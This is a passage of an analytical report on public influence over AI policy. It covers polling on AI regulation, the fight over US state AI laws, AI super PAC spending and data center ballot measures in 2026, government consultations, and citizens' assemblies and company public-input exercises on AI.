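When most people already want more AI regulation, there is less to gain from persuading the rest than from getting supporters to act. Suppose that 660 of every 1,000 adults want more regulation, about the share in Navigator Research's poll, and that 2 percent of them contact a representative about it, making 13 contacts. A course that persuaded another 100 people to want more regulation would add two contacts at that rate. A course that changed nobody's opinion but doubled the rate of contact would add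 13.

### Voting by cues

People may not need much knowledge to act well. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, studied a 1988 election in which Californians voted on five complicated, competing proposals to reform car insurance. Few voters knew the details, but those who didn't and still knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the well-informed. The industry's position served as a cue, a piece of information that stands in for detailed knowledge.

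This kind of cue works if voters know who is giving it and what that group stands to gain. Californians could assume that insurers wanted to protect their profits, so voters who wanted cheaper insurance had a good reason to vote against the insurers' position.

Cues about AI are harder to interpret. A voter who distrusts AI companies can easily interpret business groups' opposition to SB 53, California's frontier AI law. But Anthropic's support is ambiguous, since a developer may back a law because it is good, or because it is mild enough to accept and burdens competitors. Groups with neutral-sounding names can also conceal who funds them.

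Lupia's voters were also voting on specific proposals, whereas most decisions about frontier AI never reach a ballot. Cues can't make people care enough to take a side, even if they help people work out which side to take.

Civic literacy programs could cheaply teach people to read cues by covering who funds the main groups, which companies have lobbied for or against which laws, and which developers pay which evaluators. This material could fit into a 90-minute course such as Canada's, though it would need regular updates.

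### What holds back demand for oversight

A lack of knowledge about AI is probably not the main obstacle to public oversight. Americans who scored no better than guessing on the Rutgers quiz favored strict regulation by more than two to one, and in the seven-country survey, people without much education or income cared at least as much about safety as those with more. In many places, the public has paid too little attention to AI.

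The priority people give AI can change quickly without any teaching. In December 2025, only 7 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should prioritize, according to Navigator Research. The share was 11 percent in August 2026. It then rose to 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, while warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. Literacy programs are an unlikely cause, since few of them teach anything about such dangers. Even in October, AI was far behind inflation, which 61 percent chose.

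Knowledge may be more useful for telling a strong law from a weak one. Nearly everyone supports "independent safety standards," but a legislature could claim to have met that demand even if industry representatives wrote the standards and companies tested their own compliance. Most voters would not notice, but a union, newspaper or advocacy group with a few well-informed people could notice and tell them. Voters would then only need to know whom to believe.

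## Does public opinion change AI policy?

Public opinion has changed American AI policy mainly where voters could see what they objected to and vote on it directly. In November 2026, they rejected data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, in almost every local ballot measure about them. Most Americans also want stricter rules for AI companies, but few choose a candidate for that reason. Small groups of legislators, advocates and companies have largely decided the content of the rules for frontier models.

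### Why majority support may change nothing

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they favor. Suppose 700 of a legislator's 1,000 constituents favor a strict AI law and 200 oppose it. Suppose 2 percent of the supporters would change their vote over the law, and 10 percent of the opponents would, perhaps because their jobs or investments depend on AI. The legislator would lose 20 votes by backing the law and 14 by opposing it, so siding with the minority is safer, even before counting campaign donations.

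Surveys suggest that many people want AI regulated but don't consider it a top concern. More than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling company Ipsos in 2026 that the government should regulate AI. But AI was not a top answer when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds. Alec Tyson, an Ipsos pollster quoted by Techyes, said that a new issue needs a "pretty acute or powerful concern" behind it to compete with the economy and immigration.

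Legislators can respond to voters' concern about AI only if they perceive it. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff, found that 93 percent put inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while only 6 percent put AI or data centers there. Staff who rank AI this low have little reason to push an AI bill ahead of everything else competing for a legislator's time.

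Political scientists also dispute whether American policy follows average voters at all. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what people at different incomes wanted. After accounting for the wishes of affluent people and organized interest groups, they found that the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no effect of their own. Critics replied that the method could easily miss such an effect, because middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that the affluent won only slightly more often when they disagreed. But popular changes often fail whichever group supports them, and Gilens and Page found that proposals with 80 percent support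 became policy only about 43 percent of the time. Income may matter more for AI than for most subjects, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high status cared less about putting safety before innovation.

### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied that ban to federal money for broadband. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

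The lopsided vote is not clear evidence of public influence, because the strongest resistance came from people with something specific to lose. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected, defending their states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a compromise and then abandoned it. After that the clause could not pass, and even its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to strike it. The margin therefore overstates how firmly senators opposed the idea. The clause was also a small part of a huge bill on taxes and health spending, which few voters can have followed in detail.

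In December 2025, after supporters failed to add limits on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. The order, which did not need Senate approval, told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. It could not repeal state laws, but states now had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit.

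California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built SB 53 around that recommendation.

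New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators accept changes. The revised act dropped the ban, copied much of SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

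Broad public support probably made it easier for both governors to sign a bill. But each state got a weaker law than its legislature had first passed, and neither governor suffered obvious political damage as a result. Companies follow the drafts of such bills more closely than most voters do.

### What the super PACs bought

The companies and their investors then tried to influence who would write the next laws. A super PAC is an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Most of it came from two rival networks:

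- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for AI regulation.

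Leading the Future mostly avoided close races after that. *The Intercept* calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that, in *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network also lost.

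A super PAC's success rate can be misleading. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which a newsletter credited with a 92 percent success rate. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its money backed losing candidates. White concludes that AI super PACs did much the same, winning every safe race but spending most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates.

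The industry groups interpreted the results differently. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," though an AI company provides part of its funding. White finds that neither the crypto industry nor the AI industry talks as if it had lost. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

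The losses do not prove that the spending backfired. Republicans did badly across the country, so a network that backed them in close races would have lost many of those races whatever voters thought of AI. Spending can also influence legislators without winning seats. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left, and legislators who saw what it spent against Bores may hesitate to write a bill like his.

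The network's funding is also hard for voters to trace. *The Intercept* reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. Voters who rely on cues, as Californians did in the 1988 insurance vote, need to know who is paying.

### Votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states voted directly on 47 local data center measures, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counts 41 measures and also finds that this side lost only one, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

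In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot, and about 80 percent voted to overturn it, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, backed charter restrictions in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

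Support for restrictions depended on what the measure asked, as Lundry's averages show:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

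Voters in Perry, Ohio, passed the remaining measure, which set financial conditions for data centers seeking tax breaks, with 87 percent in favor. The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where only 430 people voted and about three-quarters opposed requiring an outside review and a public hearing before officials could approve large industrial projects.

The weak support for procedural rules matters for frontier AI because oversight of frontier models consists almost entirely of procedures, such as risk assessments, incident reports and outside reviews. Five small contests are limited evidence, and some voters may have disliked a rule because it covered every kind of large project. Still, people who readily vote against a building may not care much about a reporting requirement, even one that would give them more control over what gets built.

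Opposing a local data center is also different from demanding oversight of frontier models. Lundry cites a national survey by the firm TrueDot.ai in which 23 percent of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15 percent named harms from AI. Someone in the first group might be satisfied if the developer built its own power plant or moved to another county, with no change to its safety testing. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

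The two demands could still reinforce each other. A frontier developer that cannot find sites has to bargain with state governments, which could ask for safety commitments as well as cheaper power. None of the 47 measures took this approach. The new Democratic majority in Congress may go further. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the vote Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicted a large number of subpoenas for technology executives. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal documents, which a zoning vote cannot do.

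### How much AI weighed in the vote for Congress

Estimates of how many people voted on AI range from 1 percent to more than half, depending on the question:

| What the pollster asked | Result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence you? | 57% "a lot" or "some" | TrueDot.ai, first half of sample |
| How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote? | 56% "crucial" or "major" | NBC exit poll |
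| Did those positions influence you at all? If so, how much? | 33% influenced | TrueDot.ai, second half of sample |
| Were AI data centers a crucial factor? | About 25% | AP Voter Poll |
| What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers | TrueDot.ai |
| What drove your vote? | 1% AI | Cygnal |

TrueDot.ai split its sample at random, so the gap between 57 and 33 percent comes from the wording, apart from some chance variation. People asked how much something mattered tend to say that it mattered at least a little. When the pollster first let them say that it hadn't mattered, many did. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey and Cygnal is a Republican firm, so both might prefer low estimates. But an NBC poll before the election supports those estimates, as only 3 percent called AI data centers the country's most important issue.

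Other issues mattered more to voters than AI, even in surveys that let them rate several issues as important. In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran, and 73 percent immigration enforcement. The AP Voter Poll covered about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About four in ten said they meant their vote for Congress to oppose Trump, as reported in EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026). Roughly half called the cost of living and corruption crucial.

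Party loyalty also limited the effect. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes an exit poll in which most opponents of local data centers voted for Democrats. But most Republicans, 62 percent by Lundry's account, also opposed having one nearby and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers fed a broader anger about prices. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, which kept Democrats from standing out by opposing them. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult races were more willing to try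 the message.

If Reason's explanation is right, public opinion changed policy without changing many votes. Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted to halt new approvals, and Shapiro won. A poll about what drove people's votes would miss this influence, because once both candidates agree with the voters on an issue, voters can't use it to choose between them.

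The same has not happened for frontier models. Cygnal's respondents listed AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries Democrats should crack down on. Support was wide, but only 1 percent said that AI had driven their vote, and Congress would still have to decide what any law contained.

### Electricity bills, organizers and lessons

Electricity bills seem to have mobilized more people than any other issue. Prices rose 6.9 percent in 2025, and data centers accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Anger over bills helped Democrats win two seats in 2025 on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities.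 In 2026, Ruddock reports, they won a third and took control for the first time since 1996. That gave voters' representatives power over an AI company's costs.

Worry about jobs and a feeling of powerlessness also contributed. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* webinar that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, while 23 percent said that data centers had.

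Organizers turned these feelings into ballot measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to a fight that Black environmental organizers had waged for years.

No source in the record credits AI literacy programs for the votes. Their timing makes them an unlikely cause. The public was evenly split on data centers in September 2025, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and the Department of Labor's text-message course began six months later. Its lessons do not cover zoning or electricity rates. Data & Society's AI Civics, which might have covered them, was only starting up. No pollster appears to have asked voters whether they had taken a course, so a small effect is possible, but the prices and the campaigns explain the votes well enough.

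Information did not always persuade people. Brent Buchanan, who runs Cygnal, told the same webinar that he had explained to focus groups how data centers support services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants replied that those services already worked well and asked why more data centers were needed. They understood the explanation but rejected the conclusion Buchanan expected them to draw, as critics of the deficit model would predict.

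Yet the residents of Wilmington did have to learn that they could challenge a rezoning, how many signatures they needed and when to file them. They probably learned this because they were already angry and had a neighbor or an organizer to ask. This kind of civic literacy may result from mobilization more than it causes it, in which case a program would do the most good by helping people who already have a grievance.

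### What a single election can show

The local votes show that people in many places, regardless of party, will restrict data centers when a ballot lets them. The 47 votes are not independent tests, because Ohio held 21 of them and one group backed ten. Most were also in places where opponents had already organized or officials had seen a reason to hold a vote, and towns that welcome data centers seldom vote on whether to ban them. The exit polls are a useful check because they covered voters nationally, and about three-quarters opposed a data center in their community.

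The congressional results support much weaker conclusions. Democrats were running against an unpopular president during a war and a rise in prices, so the results alone cannot establish which seats data centers changed. Researchers could compare the swing in counties with a proposed data center to the swing in similar counties without one. Even a clear difference would reveal little about demand for rules on frontier models, because it would measure the effect of data centers.

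An election can also change what politicians believe about voters, and this may be its largest effect. Legislation in 2027 will be a better test of this than further analysis of the 2026 vote. The new governors of Texas and Georgia have called for pauses in data center construction, and Leading the Future still wants Congress to override state AI laws. If state legislatures restrict data centers while Congress weakens laws like SB 53, voters will have gained control over data centers but lost some control over AI models. If Congress instead requires testing before models are released, public anger about data centers will have spread to the rest of the industry.

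### Consultations in three countries

Consultations let people comment on AI policy between elections, and detailed knowledge is more useful in a comment than in a vote. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines one consultation in each of three countries, looking at who responded and whether the government showed that it had used the responses. The rates in the table are rough calculations based on each country's population.

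| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models with openly available weights | National AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | Nine weeks, 2023 | Five weeks, 2024 | Nine days, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Roughly one for every | 50,000 people | 1 million people | 700,000 people |
| Largest group | Individuals, 161 of the 447 published | Individuals, 241 | Academics, 42 |

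None of the governments advertised their consultations widely. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported difficulty finding it.

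Governments showed little sign of having used the public comments they received. The American agency's report mentioned the consultation but did not describe how the comments influenced it. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Its ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the roadmap did not identify any changes. Australia showed more evidence of using comments. It published a response that discussed particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group after people had asked for specialized oversight.

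Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia given their own account of what it did. Governments can have good reasons not to follow a few hundred comments from self-selected people, who may represent the public less well than a poll does. But they can still explain why they disagree with a comment, and two of the three did not.

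Australia's higher response may be partly due to the Robodebt scandal. The consultation overlapped with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and Aaronson and Moreno suggest that this made people more willing to take part. They also recommend teaching civic and digital literacy so that more people can contribute. Better-informed people would probably write more useful comments, and some would answer more of the 52 sub-questions. But across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, only 32 percent of people think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a consultation, and people who know how consultations usually end have a good reason not to respond.

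## Do citizens' assemblies give people influence over AI?

Organizers of citizens' assemblies choose participants by lottery, so they don't hear only from people who choose to write, as governments do when they ask for written comments. Several assemblies have deliberated on AI since 2023. Most members valued the experience and many felt they had learned a lot, but hardly anyone in power had promised beforehand to act on their conclusions.

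### How an assembly works

Choosing decision-makers at random goes back to ancient Athens, as Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *From Clicks to Consensus*, and has become popular again since the 2010s. A typical assembly has seven steps:

1. A sponsor, such as a ministry or a university, chooses the question, usually with outside advisers.
2. The organizers invite people at random. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people contacted, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days.
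3. The organizers select members from the volunteers by a second, weighted lottery. They set targets for characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views, then adjust each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. The Swiss organizers chose 40 people.
4. Members learn about the subject from experts, whom they can question. The Swiss members also heard from two members of parliament.
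5. Members deliberate in small groups, with facilitators who try to make sure that everyone speaks.
6. Members draft recommendations and vote on them. The Swiss members grouped their concerns into eight clusters, reduced these to five issues, and then wrote proposals for each.
7. The sponsor receives the recommendations and, if it has agreed to, responds to them.

The second lottery can correct some of the bias from relying on volunteers. In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), a report from the Swiss technical university that ran the assembly, 44 percent of questionnaire respondents had a degree, compared with 49 percent of the volunteers and 37.5 percent of the final 40. But organizers cannot make up for a shortage of certain kinds of volunteers. When Liverpool recruited for an assembly on AI in 2025, only five people who had never heard of AI replied,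 and four of them later declined to come.

An assembly is also too small to serve as an opinion poll. Even if the 40 Swiss members had been a perfect random sample, a 60 percent vote among them would have been consistent with anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent support in the population. An assembly can show which arguments and compromises ordinary people accept after they have had time to think.

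Canada's public AI course takes 90 minutes and could reach many people, while a four-day assembly gives a few dozen people perhaps 25 hours. An assembly also skips a difficult step between learning and policy, because the organizers deliver the members' conclusions and members don't each have to decide to contact a representative. Whether the members gain any influence then depends on how policymakers respond.

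### Denmark and Ireland

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament created to assess new technologies, began holding consensus conferences in 1987. For each one, about 15 lay people spent two weekends preparing questions, then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report for parliament and the press. The first conference was about gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterward excluded genetic engineering of animals from the first national biotechnology research program. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament allowed the technique only for dried spices.

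Parliament might have made the same decisions anyway, but the conferences had a good chance of being heard because the Board belonged to parliament and could pick subjects that legislators were about to debate. That advantage depended on political support, which ended when the Board lost its state funding and became an independent foundation in 2012.

Ireland offers the best-known example of an assembly changing the law. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each of its reports in parliament within four months. The convention recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in May 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the proposal, and 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban in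 2018.

Other Irish recommendations failed. The government never held the referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 that the convention had recommended. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

In Ireland, the government had promised to respond to the assembly's recommendations, and amending the constitution requires a referendum, so voters had the final say. Both features are uncommon elsewhere. AI laws rarely go to a referendum, so an assembly on AI usually has to rely only on a government's promise to respond.

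### Public assemblies on AI

The main public exercises on AI differ greatly in size and sponsorship:

| Exercise | People and time | Result | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | 11 people, about a week | Seven recommendations | None |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people, three weekends | Nine key messages | None |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people, one day | Proposals on deepfake scam advertisements | None in law, but a ministry ran it |
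| Liverpool City Region, 2025 | 59 people, four days | Charter of 11 principles | Three organizations signed, with no enforcer |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people, four days | 20 proposals | None |
| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | 99 invited stakeholders and members of the public, one day | Recommendations to two governments | None |
| European panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | About 150 people, three weekends | 23 recommendations, some on AI | The Commission says they will inform its work |

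The UK panel met in November 2023 during the government's AI Safety Summit on frontier models. Its members, from across England, questioned experts, attended fringe events and followed news from the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Connected by Data, a nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, organized the panel, so the government did not have to respond. Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), Connected by Data welcomed a mention of the panel in an environmental charity's write-up of an event and asked readers for other examples.

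Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organized a citizens' panel on AI during the country's 2024 presidency of the Council of the EU. The ministry sent 16,200 invitations and chose 60 people from 1,070 volunteers. It asked them how they saw the development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members presented their conclusions on May 25, 2024, and discussed the follow-up with Belgian and European representatives.

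The panel's members had limited influence over the AI Act because the EU institutions had agreed on it in December 2023, two months before the first session. The organizers also asked for broad visions instead of recommendations, which made it difficult to tell later whether anyone had adopted the members' ideas. Members did want stricter rules than the act contained on deepfakes and on keeping humans involved in decisions, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the sessions.

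Taiwan has come closest to applying the Irish model to AI. In March 2024 the digital ministry, under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. Members favored making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and holding platforms liable for fraud. In July 2024, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers. The government was already under pressure over scams, so the assembly may have influenced what the law said more than whether it passed. The assembly probably had more influence because the question was narrow and the ministry was ready to write rules. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviews Tang about using assemblies for AI more widely.

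The Liverpool assembly produced the most concrete commitment in Europe. The Civic Data Cooperative, a local body that promotes public-interest uses of data, asked residents what trustworthy and beneficial AI would look like in their region. The resulting charter received signed letters of support from all three organizations involved from the start: the regional health board, the combined authority (the regional government), and a University of Liverpool research center. The combined authority promised to build the charter's principles into its rules for handling information.

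But no one is in charge of the charter. In an independent assessment, *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) write that the signatories will have to hold themselves and one another to account. The charter calls for audits but doesn't make clear who would do them, and the Cooperative's funding was due to end in December 2025. The evaluators also saw early signs that some organizations might adopt only the parts they liked. They suggested another evaluation after 12 to 18 months, which would be between mid-2026 and early 2027.

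The Swiss proposals were more ambitious. Members wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit good practice, a label for human-made work, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The university describes the proposals as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion. No public authority had commissioned the assembly or promised to reply.

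The Scottish event was what its designers called a stakeholder assembly, rather than a citizens' assembly in the usual sense. Participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society as well as the wider public. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, one of the assembly's main recommendations was for the UK government to create a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

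The most recent exercise ended on November 22, 2026, when about 150 people from all 27 EU countries finished three weekends of work on democratic resilience. AI was one of many subjects, along with political transparency, social media and media literacy. Members handed 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026), the Commission said the proposals will inform its work on democracy. It is too early to know whether they will change anything.

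### Exercises run by AI companies

AI companies can act on public input faster than governments can, because they write the rules for their own models. They have experimented with using public input since 2023.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution," a written list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants voted online on one another's statements and could add their own. Anthropic turned the most popular statements into a public constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the company's own list. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias.

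About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The company treated the exercise as research, so it did not replace the constitution of its commercial models. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities. This changed a widely used product, but Anthropic alone decided which principles to adopt. Participants also voted without discussing the statements together, so the exercise was closer to an interactive poll than to an assembly.

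OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting democratic input. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its published rules, and changed some of the rules. Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023 on a forum where more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. This was the closest of the three to a citizens' assembly, because participants met in small online groups and put questions to experts.

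The participants had no authority over the companies, so in Bovens's terms they could participate but could not hold the companies accountable. The companies asked them how a finished model should talk to its users, but not whether to train a more powerful model or which test results should stop a release.

### What members learn and how their views change

At the end of the Liverpool assembly, members rated their current knowledge of AI, and their knowledge before the assembly as they remembered it, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Of the 52 who answered, 35 rated their earlier knowledge at 1 or 2. Nobody rated their final knowledge that low, and 40 rated it at 4 or 5.

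Self-ratings are a weak measure, however, and people who have just spent four days on a subject are likely to remember having known little beforehand. The evaluators also asked members how they would explain AI to someone else. About seven of 31 gave a reasonable definition. Another seven gave one too general to show understanding, and about a dozen mostly described useful applications. Four days may still have been enough for members to judge what local services should do with AI, which requires less technical knowledge than defining it.

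The evaluators write that the room "became more polarised" by the end. Their own figures show something different. Members rated the effect they expected AI to have on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive):

| Rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 to 7 | 25 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 28 |
| No opinion | 6 | 0 |

Fewer people ended up in the middle, but almost everyone who left it became more positive. This was mostly a shift in one direction, not polarization into two opposing camps. Among the 28 people whose answers the evaluators could follow individually, 14 became more positive, five stayed the same, three became more negative, and six had started without an opinion.

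On average, the Swiss members also viewed AI more favorably by the end, and the change was statistically significant. Learning may have reassured people who knew little about AI except its dangers. One Liverpool member who had previously "demonised" AI said the assembly had increased their trust in it. But audience members at the Harvard event on extinction risk became much more worried after a few hours of discussion. The direction of change seems to depend heavily on what people hear.

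The Liverpool organizers devoted the first day to the opportunities of AI and planned to balance this on the second. But only half the tables discussed harms in any depth on the second day, so the organizers added a session on risks on the third. The evaluators write that many members had already formed positive views by then. At least one facilitator also encouraged a table to be positive. On the first day, one member said it was "almost like trying to convince us" that AI was good for people.

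Most members did not feel manipulated. In the survey, 50 of 52 agreed that the information was fair and balanced, and nobody disagreed. Swiss members rated the university's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But members will not notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. A better test would randomly divide members into groups that hear the benefits and the risks in different orders, and then compare their votes.

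### Reaching people outside the room

An assembly can inform the wider public only if other people hear about it. Of 31 Liverpool members who answered the last survey, 27 said they would tell others about the charter. They estimated that they had already told at least 799 people, more than 400 of them through one member's blog post. The region has about 1.6 million residents, so that is roughly one in 2,000. The Cooperative had planned a podcast to start public discussion around the time of the assembly, but the podcast came out four months later. The Cooperative also had no staff to post on social media during the sessions.

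Oregon uses citizen panels to reach far more people at low cost. Since 2010, panels of about 20 randomly chosen voters have each spent several days studying a state ballot measure and written a one-page statement of the main facts and arguments. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet that goes to every household with a voter. In a survey experiment by the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues, support for a proposal on mandatory prison sentences fell sharply among people who read the panel's statement.

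This arrangement combines an assembly with mass education. A small group studies the issue in depth, and everyone else gets a short summary from people with no stake in the outcome. It suits the way voters use cues, described earlier, because a panel of ordinary citizens is easier to trust than a lobby group with a neutral-sounding name. Nobody appears to have tried it for AI, though the local votes on data centers in November 2026 would have been a good place to start.

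The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to assemblies because they leave out the wider public. When an assembly of 60 decides, everyone else has to defer to people they did not choose and whose reasoning they did not follow. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes. Her objection is strong against assemblies that make binding decisions, but these are rare. It is much weaker against Ireland's and Oregon's, where the decision went to all voters. When an assembly only advises a ministry, the more pressing worry is that the ministry will use the assembly's work to justify what it already planned to do.

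### Who frames the question

Critics call this use of assemblies "citizenwashing." For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) attended every session of two panels, the Belgian one on AI and an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds. They argue that the organizers used three methods to steer members toward existing policy, which technology companies had lobbied heavily to shape.

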